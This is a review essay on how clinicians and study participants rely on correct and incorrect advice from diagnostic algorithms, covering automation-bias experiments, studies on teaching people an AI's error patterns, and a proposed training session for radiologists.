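Experience seems to help clinicians resist wrong advice but might also lead them to resist good advice. A small experiment in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) appears to show both effects.

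The researchers tested a program called ADIS, which underlines sentences in a child's medical notes that match the official criteria for autism. It counts the matches and suggests whether the child meets the threshold for a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, 11 of whom had completed their medical training, each read the notes of four real children, two with the program's help and two without. They decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation, and the researchers compared their decisions with an expert's diagnosis. The program's initial suggestion was wrong for two of the eight children in the study, but the clinicians did not know this.

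These are the shares of correct decisions, with the counts that the percentages imply:

| | ADIS right | ADIS wrong | Without ADIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training complete | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Medical training not complete | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The trainees were wrong every time the program was wrong. The fully trained clinicians did worse with right advice than with wrong advice or none. Leroy and colleagues call this productive scepticism that could sometimes become excessive. They also conclude that expertise makes clinicians rely too heavily on their own ideas when the AI is right.

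The counts are too small to support that. With correct advice, the trained clinicians made 9 correct decisions out of 16. They would have made 11 if they had been as accurate as they were without the program. The difference between the two groups' patterns was statistically significant (p = .031), but it depends on ten decisions made with wrong advice about just two children, so the particular difficulties of either case could explain much of the result.

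One of the two cases was also flawed because the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes saying that the child, whom they called River, had autism. The program suggested otherwise. Four of the six decisions that trained clinicians made with wrong advice were about River, and two of those four were correct. Clinicians who got River right may have believed the notes. Without the program, three of the four trainees who read River's notes made the correct decision, but neither of the two trained clinicians did.

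We also can't tell whether anyone rejected the program's advice. The clinicians gave no answer before seeing the advice, and they could move a slider that made the program stricter or more lenient, which might change its suggestion. Some "wrong" decisions may have been sensible, because a careful doctor might refer a child who turns out not to have autism.

The experiment shows fairly clearly that the clinicians had little sense of when the program was wrong. On a scale from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident), their average confidence was 1.40 when its suggestion was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. If they didn't notice its errors, any scepticism among the experienced clinicians predated the experiment.

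### Clinicians who made little use of good advice

There is better evidence that clinicians fail to benefit from accurate algorithms. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in which physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own.

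But physicians with access to GPT-4 may not have received a diagnosis from it. One who asked only about a single symptom could score low without having rejected any advice. Those who saw a correct diagnosis and passed it over may have been confident in their own answer. Such under-reliance may have nothing to do with earlier errors, so it is weak evidence that seeing an algorithm fail makes clinicians turn away from it.

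The evidence from colonoscopy is more encouraging. During the procedure, software marks suspected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the live video. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. Software like this sometimes marks harmless folds and bubbles, but doctors can usually dismiss those marks within seconds. Detection probably wouldn't have improved this much if each false alarm had made doctors much less willing to look where the software pointed. However, the detection rates don't show how many correct marks doctors ignored, and false alarms may bother doctors less than missed growths would.

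A doctor who stops using such software may find that her own skill has declined. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' detection rate without AI was 28.4% before they began using it routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared the two periods, so something else may have caused the drop. But if routine use weakens unaided skill, a doctor who judges her current skill by her past performance will overestimate what she gains by rejecting the software.

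### When does a clinician find out?

Colonoscopy is unusual because the doctor can check the software's marks while the patient is still in front of her. A radiologist can also catch an error immediately when she sees a tumour that a program has failed to mark, as can a nurse when a patient whom a program rates as stable is plainly getting worse. Clinicians notice these errors immediately because they already have good evidence against the algorithm, so the errors they notice this way are a biased sample, weighted toward cases that people find easy.

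Other errors can take much longer to surface, as in breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists read the mammograms in one group with AI support. In that group, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening and, given the trial's specificity of 98.5%, recalled roughly 15 healthy women per 1,000 for further tests. Another 1.55 cancers per 1,000 were diagnosed before the next round of screening.

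So clinicians learn of about ten false alarms for every missed cancer, and they learn of the false alarms first. A radiologist who forms her opinion of the system in its first few months will have seen many needless recalls and hardly any misses. By the time she learns of a missed cancer, she may no longer remember whether she or the program cleared the scan. The tumour may also have been invisible at the time, in which case better reading would not have found it.

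Even an accurate account of such a miss could mislead her unless she knows how often cancers are missed without the program. In the group with standard reading, 1.76 cancers per 1,000 were diagnosed between screening rounds, slightly more than with AI support. Sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. The figures for AI support describe radiologists and AI working together, so they can't be used to determine which was responsible for a particular miss.

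Some failures can't be seen in single cases. Sánchez describes a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when researchers tested it independently. They found a 63% chance that it would give a patient with sepsis a higher risk rating than a patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians can recognise a rating that contradicts the patient in front of them, but routine use had not revealed that the program's risk estimates had become less reliable across patients as a whole. Finding that out required comparing its predictions with the results of many patients.

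Clinicians can also keep following bad advice from an algorithm they no longer use. Columbia Business School describes a study by Xuelin Li of decision software rigged to recommend certain long-acting opioid painkillers. Doctors who used the software prescribed too many of these drugs, and continued to do so for years after they stopped using it, even when they had moved elsewhere and faced new state regulations. Apparently they had not recognised that its advice was wrong.

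## Does training people on failures make them reject correct advice?

Training doctors on failures might have helped them spot bad advice from the rigged prescribing software, but it could also make people reject correct advice.

The most relevant experiments don't establish whether training people on an aid's failures makes them reject correct advice. People who have experienced these failures check the aid's output more carefully and sometimes follow less of its wrong advice, but the main results don't show how often they reject its correct advice. Checking every recommendation may take extra time, but it isn't algorithm aversion if the person still accepts all the correct ones.

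### A simulated spacecraft

Most of this evidence comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology, where the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues taught engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. The system runs by itself until something breaks, such as a leaking valve or a sensor giving false readings. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can accept the diagnosis or work out the fault herself. The right repair takes 60 seconds, while a wrong one leaves the fault in place.

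The aid can fail in two ways. If it misses a fault, no alarm sounds, and a user who also overlooks the fault makes an omission error. If it raises the alarm but names the wrong fault, a user who orders the wrong repair on its advice makes a commission error.

The simulation also measures how carefully people check. Tank levels, flow rates and graphs of recent readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and they disappear after ten seconds. The software logs every click. Since the researchers know which readings distinguish one fault from another, they can calculate what share of the necessary readings an operator looked at before accepting a diagnosis. An operator who opens three of the four readings needed to verify a diagnosis scores 75%. Meanwhile, she also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random.

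This is more than researchers usually know about a radiologist, who may accept a program's mark after a careful search or after a glance.

### Training on wrong diagnoses and missed faults

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier training experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper with 24 participants. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it might fail. In the test that followed, the first group checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they checked the system no more than the others did while the aid showed no alarm.

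The training made people more careful, but that doesn't tell us how many mistakes it prevented. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that 21% of participants, or about five people, followed a wrong diagnosis. With so few errors, the study could have shown that the training reduced them only if they were split very unevenly between the groups.

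Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey then tested the opposite kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of practice, the system developed ten faults. The aid detected and diagnosed all ten correctly for half of the students, but missed two for the others. After each 20-minute unit, the experimenter told the students in this second group how well they had detected the faults, so that they would notice both misses.

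The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last. These were the results:

| | Only told about failures | Experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm showed | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
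| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had experienced missed faults looked at about a third more readings when the aid gave no alarm than students who had only been told about failures, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault it missed. The second comparison involves very few people (apparently 8 of 10 compared with 2 of 11), but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. By the second missed fault, the students who had only been told did almost as well. They seem to have learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. The training would still be worthwhile in a hospital, where the first failure may be a missed cancer.

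The training made no detectable difference to how students responded to the aid's diagnoses. Both groups checked the diagnoses equally thoroughly, and about three-quarters of all students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end. Students who caught that error had checked 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, when the aid was right, compared with 49% for students who missed it.

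Bahner and colleagues conclude that people adjust their reliance separately for each of an aid's functions. If failures during training made people distrust the whole aid, students who had seen it miss faults should also have become warier of its diagnoses. The results are some evidence against this, although with 23 people only a large difference between groups would show up. They also conflict with a 1996 study by Muir and Moray, cited in the same paper, which found that distrust did spread from one function of a system to another. Longoni and colleagues reported an even wider spread, from one algorithm to another.

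This separation limits both the harm and the benefits of failure training. A radiologist trained on tumours that a program missed might search unmarked scans more carefully and still accept its false marks. Roughly this happened in a later experiment on a similar simulation. For three and a half hours, 45 people trained with an aid that either worked perfectly, sometimes gave wrong diagnoses or sometimes missed faults. A week later, they spent three hours with an aid that failed in both ways. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis.

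The same experiment suggests that a loss of trust caused by training may be temporary. People's trust in the aid differed after the three kinds of training, but these differences disappeared during the test. The main findings concern trust and what people did when the aid failed, so they don't show whether anyone rejected its correct diagnoses while those differences lasted.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. Their conclusion fits the experiments better if it refers to briefings and warnings rather than to practice with failures. Everyone in Bahner and colleagues' experiment had received a warning, and most of those who had received only a warning overlooked the first fault the automation missed. Experiencing failures helped more, though it didn't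 eliminate errors. Two years after the review, Manzey and colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures "may provide an effective countermeasure".

### One failure, then twenty correct diagnoses

A larger experiment tested what happens when an aid fails early and then works well. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) first reported it, and Manzey and colleagues described it again in their 2012 paper. The sample and results are the same, so the two papers are one piece of evidence.

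The researchers expected trust to depend on two opposing processes. Each correct diagnosis would make people trust the aid a little more and check it a little less, and as long as nothing went wrong, they would have no reason to stop. Each failure would have the opposite, stronger effect.

In the experiment, 88 engineering students were randomly assigned to four groups of 22. All of them had practised with an aid that was always right and had been told that its reliability was high but not perfect. In every session, the aid's last diagnosis was wrong, after either 5 or 20 correct ones. This was the aid's first failure for half of the students, while the other half had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session.

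The researchers tracked how much students in the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses trusted the aid, using ratings on a ten-point scale. In the group without an early failure, trust started fairly high and rose during the first three half-hour blocks. After the failure at the end of the fourth block, it fell to slightly below its starting level. In the group with an early failure, trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. The final failure lowered this group's trust again, though less than the early one had.

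We can't tell whether twenty to one is an overreaction, because a rating of trust on a ten-point scale isn't an estimate of accuracy and can't be compared with a result from Bayes' rule. Some lasting difference between the groups was reasonable, since just before the final failure, one group had seen the aid get all 20 diagnoses right and the other had seen it get 20 out of 21.

Students who experienced an early failure checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% in the group without one. They kept checking more throughout the session, even as their trust recovered. Despite the extra checking, the two groups did not differ reliably in how long they took to confirm or veto a diagnosis.

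At the end of the session, these numbers of students followed the wrong diagnosis:

| Correct diagnoses just before it | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Manzey and colleagues report a statistically significant overall difference (p < .03). However, the result is borderline. With an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, there is about a 5% probability that a difference this large would occur by chance.

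Nearly all of the benefit also came from the students who had only five correct diagnoses between the two failures. Among those who had 20, three students who hadn't seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two who had. Manzey and colleagues argue that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. The students' checking supports this, but too few of them followed the wrong diagnosis to show whether the protection lasted.

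### How often did people reject correct diagnoses?

The experiment with 88 students could have answered the main question, but neither paper reports how many correct diagnoses each group vetoed. To manage each fault, a student had to confirm or veto the aid's diagnosis, and the researchers used the time of that decision to measure how long checking took. In the two longer groups, each student judged 20 correct diagnoses, for a total of 440 decisions per group. If students with an early failure had vetoed many more of the 440 than the others did, that would be evidence that the failure had made them reject correct advice. Nearly equal numbers would be good evidence that it had not.

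Manzey and colleagues measured something close to this in the first experiment of their 2012 paper, but only before the aid had failed. They assigned 56 students to work either without an aid or with one of three versions of it. In each block of six faults, they recorded how often a student's first repair order was correct. The aid diagnosed all of these faults correctly, and among students who had it, the share rose from between 81% and 86% to about 100%. Students without it averaged 91% over the same period. So people who had only been warned that the aid could fail still made excellent use of its correct advice.

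Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students using the aid followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. In the next block everyone worked without the aid, so the researchers could test how well students had kept their own skills. The experiment therefore recorded how people used correct advice before a failure but not after it.

This table sets out what each of the simulation experiments can tell us:

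| Failures that people experienced | Participants | Effect of the experience | Use of correct advice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses in training | 24 | More checking of diagnoses, but not when no alarm showed | Checking measured; rejections not among the main findings |
| Missed faults in training | 23 | More checking when no alarm showed, and fewer omission errors at first; no change for diagnoses | Checking measured; rejections not reported |
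| Wrong diagnoses or missed faults in training, a week before the test | 45 | Very high automation bias towards wrong diagnoses after training on missed faults; differences in trust disappeared | Rejections not among the main findings |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start of the session | 88 | Lower trust for a time, more checking, fewer commission errors | Trust and checking measured; rejections not reported |

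We can't infer from the results on trust whether people rejected correct advice. Students in the last experiment trusted the aid less after its early failure, but they may still have confirmed all its correct diagnoses. Their lower ratings could mean only that they no longer thought it was perfect.

More checking isn't rejection either, and may even lead people to use more correct advice. An operator who doubts a diagnosis and checks the readings will usually find that it is right, but without checking she has only her suspicion to go on. We also can't say that the students checked too much, because they knew only that the aid's reliability was high and had been told to check it every time.

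People can check a diagnosis and still not notice that it is wrong. Of the 18 students in the 2012 paper's first experiment who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to show it was wrong. In the experiment with 88 students, 5 of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. The researchers stopped the simulation immediately afterwards and asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five couldn't report them correctly, and three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

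In the first experiment, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who followed the diagnosis went through the readings at their usual pace. A trainer who judges a course by how many readings people open could therefore overestimate its benefits.

A small increase in rejections could cancel those benefits. Suppose an aid gets 95 diagnoses in 100 right, and training lowers the share of wrong diagnoses that people follow from 20% to 5%, about the difference in the experiment with 88 students. That prevents 0.75 errors per 100 diagnoses (15% of 5). If every rejected correct diagnosis led to an error, the training would do more harm than good once it made people reject an additional 0.8% of the 95 correct ones. In a group with 440 correct diagnoses, that would be three or four extra rejections.

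Rejecting a correct diagnosis does less harm than this in the simulation, because the operator can still work out the fault herself. If she gets 91% of faults right on her own, as the students without an aid did, rejections of correct diagnoses would have to rise by about 8 percentage points to cancel the benefit. The harm from overcorrection therefore depends heavily on how accurate people are without the algorithm.

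The experiments with missed faults did not count how often people rejected an aid's correct silence. When nothing is wrong, an aid's silence is correct advice, but an operator who has become too wary might report a fault that doesn't exist. Similarly, a radiologist who has learned to distrust a breast screening program's silence might recall more healthy women for tests. Bahner and colleagues counted the faults that students overlooked, but not any false reports they made.

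### Would clinicians react in the same way?

Even a full count of the students' vetoes would not show how clinicians would respond, because the students could find out whether the aid was right. They had practised for hours and passed a test on identifying faults, and the readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, so a suspicious student could check it within seconds. A radiologist who looks again at a faint shadow may be no surer than before. If she has just watched a program fail, she may go with her own first impression, even when the program is right. The same loss of trust could therefore lead to more checking in the simulation and more rejection of correct advice in a clinic.

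This difference may also help reconcile the Berlin results with the 2015 forecasting experiments. Participants in the airline task could not check a forecast before betting, so if seeing errors made them doubt the model, they could act on that doubt only by rejecting its forecasts. The students could check each diagnosis and accept it if it was right. No experiment described here varied whether people could check the advice, so this explanation remains a guess.

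Clinical experience alone probably doesn't remove the need for failure training, since Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices. But evidence that clinicians follow bad advice doesn't show how they would respond to good advice after training.

None of the clinical experiments discussed so far can show whether failure training makes clinicians reject correct advice. Dratsch and colleagues started everyone in their mammography experiment with correct suggestions, which is the opposite of failure training, and the trial of physicians trained in AI literacy had no untrained group.

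How often the aid fails in training matters too. In Bahner and colleagues' training, the aid missed two faults in ten, a slightly higher rate than the two in 14 it missed in the test. In the experiment with 88 students, the aid failed once before a run of correct diagnoses. The students' experience was therefore not far from the aid's real record. A course for radiologists might instead consist mostly of selected failures, because a representative sample from an accurate program would contain very few. If a program misreads 5 scans in 100, a trainer needs 190 correct readings to show ten failures in their true proportion.

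## What should people be taught alongside the failures?

Few hospitals could spare a radiologist for 200 practice scans, so a trainer who wants to show her ten failures has to leave out most of the successes. The trainer can make up for this by telling her more about the program or choosing the examples differently. The options differ in what she can work out from them:

| Lesson | What the learner can infer | What she still doesn't know |
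|---|---|---|
| Selected failures alone | The program can fail, and what some failures look like | How often it fails, and whether the failures have a pattern |
| Selected failures and the true error rate | How often it fails overall | Which recommendations to doubt |
| A representative run of cases with outcomes | Roughly how often it fails and, if she answers first, how she compares | Which kinds of case it fails on, because she sees few failures |
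| Matched pairs of success and failure | Which differences between similar cases go with failure | How common each kind of case is |
| A rule with error rates for each kind of case | When to doubt the program, and how much | Whether she can recognise those cases at work |

Selected failures can give her a wrong idea of how often the program fails and which cases it finds difficult. Suppose eight of the ten tumours it missed were in patients over 60. That looks like a weakness with older patients, but if 80% of all patients with tumours are over 60, the program does no worse with them than with anyone else. She can find this out only by also looking at the tumours it caught. A representative run of cases avoids the problem, but she will learn more slowly from it because it contains few failures. If a program misreads 5% of scans, a run of 40 will contain two failures on average, and about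 one run in eight will contain none.

Clinicians may need help to avoid both trusting an algorithm too much and ignoring it when it is right. Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy skepticism in AI*, describe clinicians who unconditionally trusted a program's predictions about patients, including some that its developers knew were wrong. But *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites controlled studies of second-opinion systems in which ignoring the system was the more common and more serious problem. Teaching clinicians only reasons to doubt an algorithm could make that problem worse.

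The experiments below tested online workers rather than clinicians, and none compared all five lessons.

### How easily do people learn where an algorithm fails?

An algorithm's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn this boundary from experience. Workers watched objects of various shapes, colours and sizes pass along a virtual assembly line, while an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button to get the correct answer, but they earned nothing for doing so. They could not judge the objects themselves, so they could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

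In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. After a costly mistake, one worker stopped accepting its answers about small red circles but went on accepting them for small blue ones. She had to learn separately that it was wrong about those too, and she realised that colour didn't matter only after making a mistake on another red one. She made most of her mistakes in the first 45 rounds or so, while learning a rule that a trainer could have told her in one sentence.

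Workers earned less when Marvin's failures followed two rules instead of one, and generally less when the objects had more features to consider. When Marvin failed on only 70% or 85% of one kind of object and never on the others, workers' choices still improved with practice. But when it failed on 85% of one kind and 15% of everything else, they stayed close to 50% correct, although someone who knew the rule would have been right 85% of the time. This may be partly because workers gained little money by learning the rule, since accepting Marvin's answers about the objects it usually got right earned an average of only 1 cent each.

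Less regular failures also seemed to make workers reject more right answers. When Marvin failed on 70% of one kind of object, there were more rounds in which fewer than half of the workers accepted its correct answer. Some of these rejections were probably sensible, because Marvin was sometimes right about objects it usually got wrong. The researchers excluded the worst-performing quarter of workers, so people in general may find error boundaries harder to learn than these results suggest. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

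### Choosing the examples

A trainer could speed up this learning by choosing informative cases. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, describe a way to do this automatically:

1. Take a set of cases with known answers that the AI was not trained on. For each one, work out whether the person or the AI is likely to make the smaller error.
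2. Simulate a learner who treats a new case like any taught example that it closely resembles, and otherwise follows her old habits.
3. Try each case as the next example, along with different limits on how similar a new case must be for the lesson to apply. Keep the combination that most reduces the simulated learner's errors.
4. Repeat until there are enough examples.

In the strictest version, a lesson can cover only cases where the same choice is best, either trusting oneself or trusting the AI. The method then achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size, if real learners behave like the simulated one. When people trust the AI too little on some kind of case, the method will pick an example where the AI succeeded rather than a failure.

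For each example, the learner answers first, then sees the correct answer and the AI's. She also sees two similar cases, which work much like a matched pair, and words typical of that kind of case. She should trust the AI in one of the two cases and herself in the other. Finally, she writes her own rule.

The researchers tested these lessons on questions about Wikipedia passages. Participants could answer each question themselves or leave it to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. One group of 50 studied nine examples chosen by the method. Another 50 studied examples chosen differently, without the similar cases or typical words. A third group of 50 had no lessons but, unlike the other two, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Everyone then answered 15 questions. The AI would get seven of them right and eight wrong.

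Overall, the lessons made almost no difference. On a 100-point measure of how closely answers matched the correct ones, people taught by the method scored 58.2 and untaught people 57.6. The taught group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). They also left more questions to it (55% against 49%), so the lessons did not discourage them from using it. Mozannar and colleagues don't give separate rates for right and wrong advice, but they report that the taught group used the AI more often when it was wrong. The untaught group had an advantage here because they could see a bad answer before accepting it.

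Half of the people taught by the method worked out the right lessons, for example that the AI was good at one topic and bad at another, compared with 14 of the 50 taught the other way. Those who got the lessons right scored 62.8, and those who didn't scored 53.5. People who are good at spotting patterns may also be good at answering questions, so understanding the lessons may not explain the whole difference. Still, half of the learners missed a pattern that had no exceptions, so it seems unwise to leave people to find such patterns for themselves.

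### Stating the rule

In later work, the researchers wrote the rules for the learners. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts by recording how people answer without an AI and when they choose to use one. A program then places similar cases near each other on a kind of map and searches for regions where people would make fewer errors if they changed their habits. Each region must be neither too small nor too large, most of its cases should call for the same choice, and the change must prevent enough errors to be worth teaching.

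A language model then compares examples from inside and outside the region and describes the region. The program looks for a case outside the region that fits the description well and a case inside that fits it badly, adds both to the examples, and prompts the model for a better description. In one illustration, the model first described highways at night in any weather. After the program found a busy city street that also fitted this description fairly well, the model added that the highways had little traffic.

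The researchers tested the rules on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. Everyone first saw a card that listed the AI's inputs, its accuracy and the average person's accuracy. Some people then took lessons in which they tried a case from each region, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the region's rule and the human and AI accuracy there. During the test, some saw a recommendation to use or ignore the AI next to each case in one of the regions.

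| | Traffic lights: correct | Traffic lights: used AI's answer | Exam questions: correct | Exam questions: used AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | – | 52.8% | – |
| AI alone | 79.0% | – | 72.9% | – |
| AI and card | 77.2% | 16.5% | 75.0% | 40.0% |
| AI, card and lessons | 82.6% | 25.5% | 74.4% | 40.6% |
| AI, card and recommendations | 81.4% | 21.4% | 69.8% | 34.2% |
| AI, card, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 34.5% |

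The lessons improved accuracy on the traffic-light task by 5.4 percentage points (p = .042 after correction for multiple comparisons), and people used the AI more. The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI's explanations already showed when its answers were uncertain, and that the AI outperformed people by so much that the lessons could add little.

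The written rules may not have caused the improvement. Another group practised on examples from regions found by a different method and learned the right answers, but read no rules. They got 80.4% of the traffic-light cases right, and chance could easily explain the 2.2-point difference between the groups.

"Used AI's answer" also counts only how often people pressed a button to accept the answer, so it can't show whether they used more right advice, more wrong advice or both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people use AI advice, calls what this measures "mere reliance".

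The card also shows how a true statement about an algorithm's weaknesses can be hard to use. According to the card, the AI was right on 62% of photographs with one to four traffic lights and 86% of those with none. Someone trying to find out whether a photograph has any lights can't tell which figure applies. She can only conclude that the AI often misses lights, so its "no" needs checking. Similarly, a radiologist who is told that a program misses small tumours has a reason to search the scans it has cleared, but doesn't know which ones to search. A more useful rule would be based on something she can see before she knows the diagnosis, such as old scarring.

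Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested rules that people could apply as they worked. Their 225 participants identified fake reviews, satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI described to them as 90% accurate. Ten of the 30 cases were of kinds on which the AI did much worse than usual. Beside each of these, some of the people with help also saw a note giving the AI's accuracy on that kind of case.

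The notes helped people catch the AI's failures, and people who saw them also relied on it more in the other 20 cases. Since everyone with an AI had the same 90% figure, this is fairly direct evidence that telling people where an algorithm fails need not make them distrust it everywhere. People seem to have taken the absence of a note as a good sign. But the benefit depended on the task. A note can't help much if the failure is obvious, or if the person knows the AI is probably wrong but can't find the right answer.

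### Following right and wrong advice

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, counted responses to right and wrong advice separately. They asked 272 American adults to use facts such as age, education and working hours to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. Participants with an AI did ten practice cases and then 40 paid ones. The AI was wrong in two of the practice cases and eight of the paid ones, so it was 80% accurate in both, as it was on a much larger test set. After every case, participants learned whether their own answer was right.

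One group saw only the AI's answers. Other groups also saw either its overall accuracy, which was 80%, or its confidence in each answer. The last group saw the 80% figure and the AI's accuracy for similar people. The paper reports how each kind of information changed the odds of following the advice, so the percentages below for following it are approximations for a participant of average age and practice score.

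| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 93% | 74% | 79.0% |
| 80% accuracy stated | 94% | 79% | 79.6% |
| Confidence shown | 96% | 72% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy for similar people shown | 97% | 70% | 81.5% |

People without an AI got 78.0% of answers right. All three kinds of information made people significantly more likely to follow correct advice, but none significantly changed how often they followed wrong advice overall. Stating the 80% figure seems to have made people slightly more willing to follow any advice, and it barely improved their answers. This is roughly as expected, because people can't tell from an overall rate which answers are wrong.

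The figures for individual cases, which gave the AI's accuracy for similar people, helped participants tell right advice from wrong only when the figures were informative. Behzad and colleagues chose the AI's errors so that half came with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. Low figures reduced the odds that participants followed the wrong answer by about 45%, while high figures raised them by almost 90%. These effects largely cancelled out, so the small overall change in the table partly reflects the researchers' choice of errors.

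Of the studies here, this one also comes closest to testing a representative run. People who had seen the AI fail at its true rate still followed well over 90% of its correct advice. But every group with an AI had the same practice, so we don't know how they would have behaved without that practice. Participants also gave no answer before seeing the advice, so the figure includes many who would have given the same answer anyway.

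### What if the failures have no pattern?

Trainers can teach people a rule for when an algorithm fails only if its mistakes follow a pattern. Behzad and colleagues obtained their figures for similar people by training a second model, a decision tree, to predict the first one's mistakes from a series of questions about each person. Even with 517 nodes, far more than anyone could memorise, the tree was only 66% accurate. Mozannar and colleagues had originally analysed the errors of a real question-answering model but found only a few small areas where it did badly, which is partly why they used a simulated AI whose failures depended on the topic.

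Neither model was clinical, but clinical models' failures may be no easier to recognise. A program may misread a scan because of details in the image that no radiologist would notice. In that case, a lesson about failures could give her a reason to doubt the program without helping her tell which readings to doubt.

The overall error rate would still help a hospital decide whether to use the program. In the earlier example, a radiologist who was right on 80 scans in 100 did best to follow all the advice of a program that was right on 90, unless she could tell from the scans which of them was right. If a lesson made her randomly reject a fifth of the advice she disagreed with, she would get 88 scans right instead of 90. If the program were right on only 75, she would do better to ignore it.

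The model's rate has to be given with the clinicians' own rate so that people can compare the two. The model's rate may also need repeating. Mozannar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust in it, but the effect faded quickly once people had seen the model in use.

A useful pattern may also lie outside the scan. In the earlier biopsy example, the better machine was right about only half of the patients it flagged, but about 81 of the 82 it cleared. A doctor can use that difference without having to recognise which patients are difficult. She may also have information that the algorithm lacks. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient takes his medication when his electronic records don't show it. A trainer who can't say which cases look difficult can still tell doctors what information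 the program uses.

### A session of 40 cases

Suppose the failures follow a pattern, as with the earlier program, which was right on 50% of scans with old scarring, 94% of other scans and 90% overall. Radiologists working alone are right on 70% of scans with scarring, 81% of the others and 80% overall. These numbers are invented, but a hospital would need real ones like them before planning the session.

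The trainer begins by stating all six rates. The trainer also says that the first ten scans are an ordinary sample and that the other 30 contain extra failures, so that nobody mistakes the share of failures in those 30 for the program's error rate.

| Part | Program right | Program wrong | Feedback | Evidence or inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample, 10 scans | 9 | 1 | The diagnosis after each scan, and a running score for the program and the radiologist | Evidence that feedback matters, from the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The benefit of a representative sample is an inference. |
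| Scarring, 10 scans | 6 | 4 | The diagnosis after each scan, then the rule and its rates | Some evidence from online workers for contrasting cases and stated rules. The benefit for radiologists is an inference. |
| Test, 20 scans | 14 | 6 | None until the end | The need for both right and wrong advice follows from the definition of appropriate reliance. The exact mix is a judgment. |

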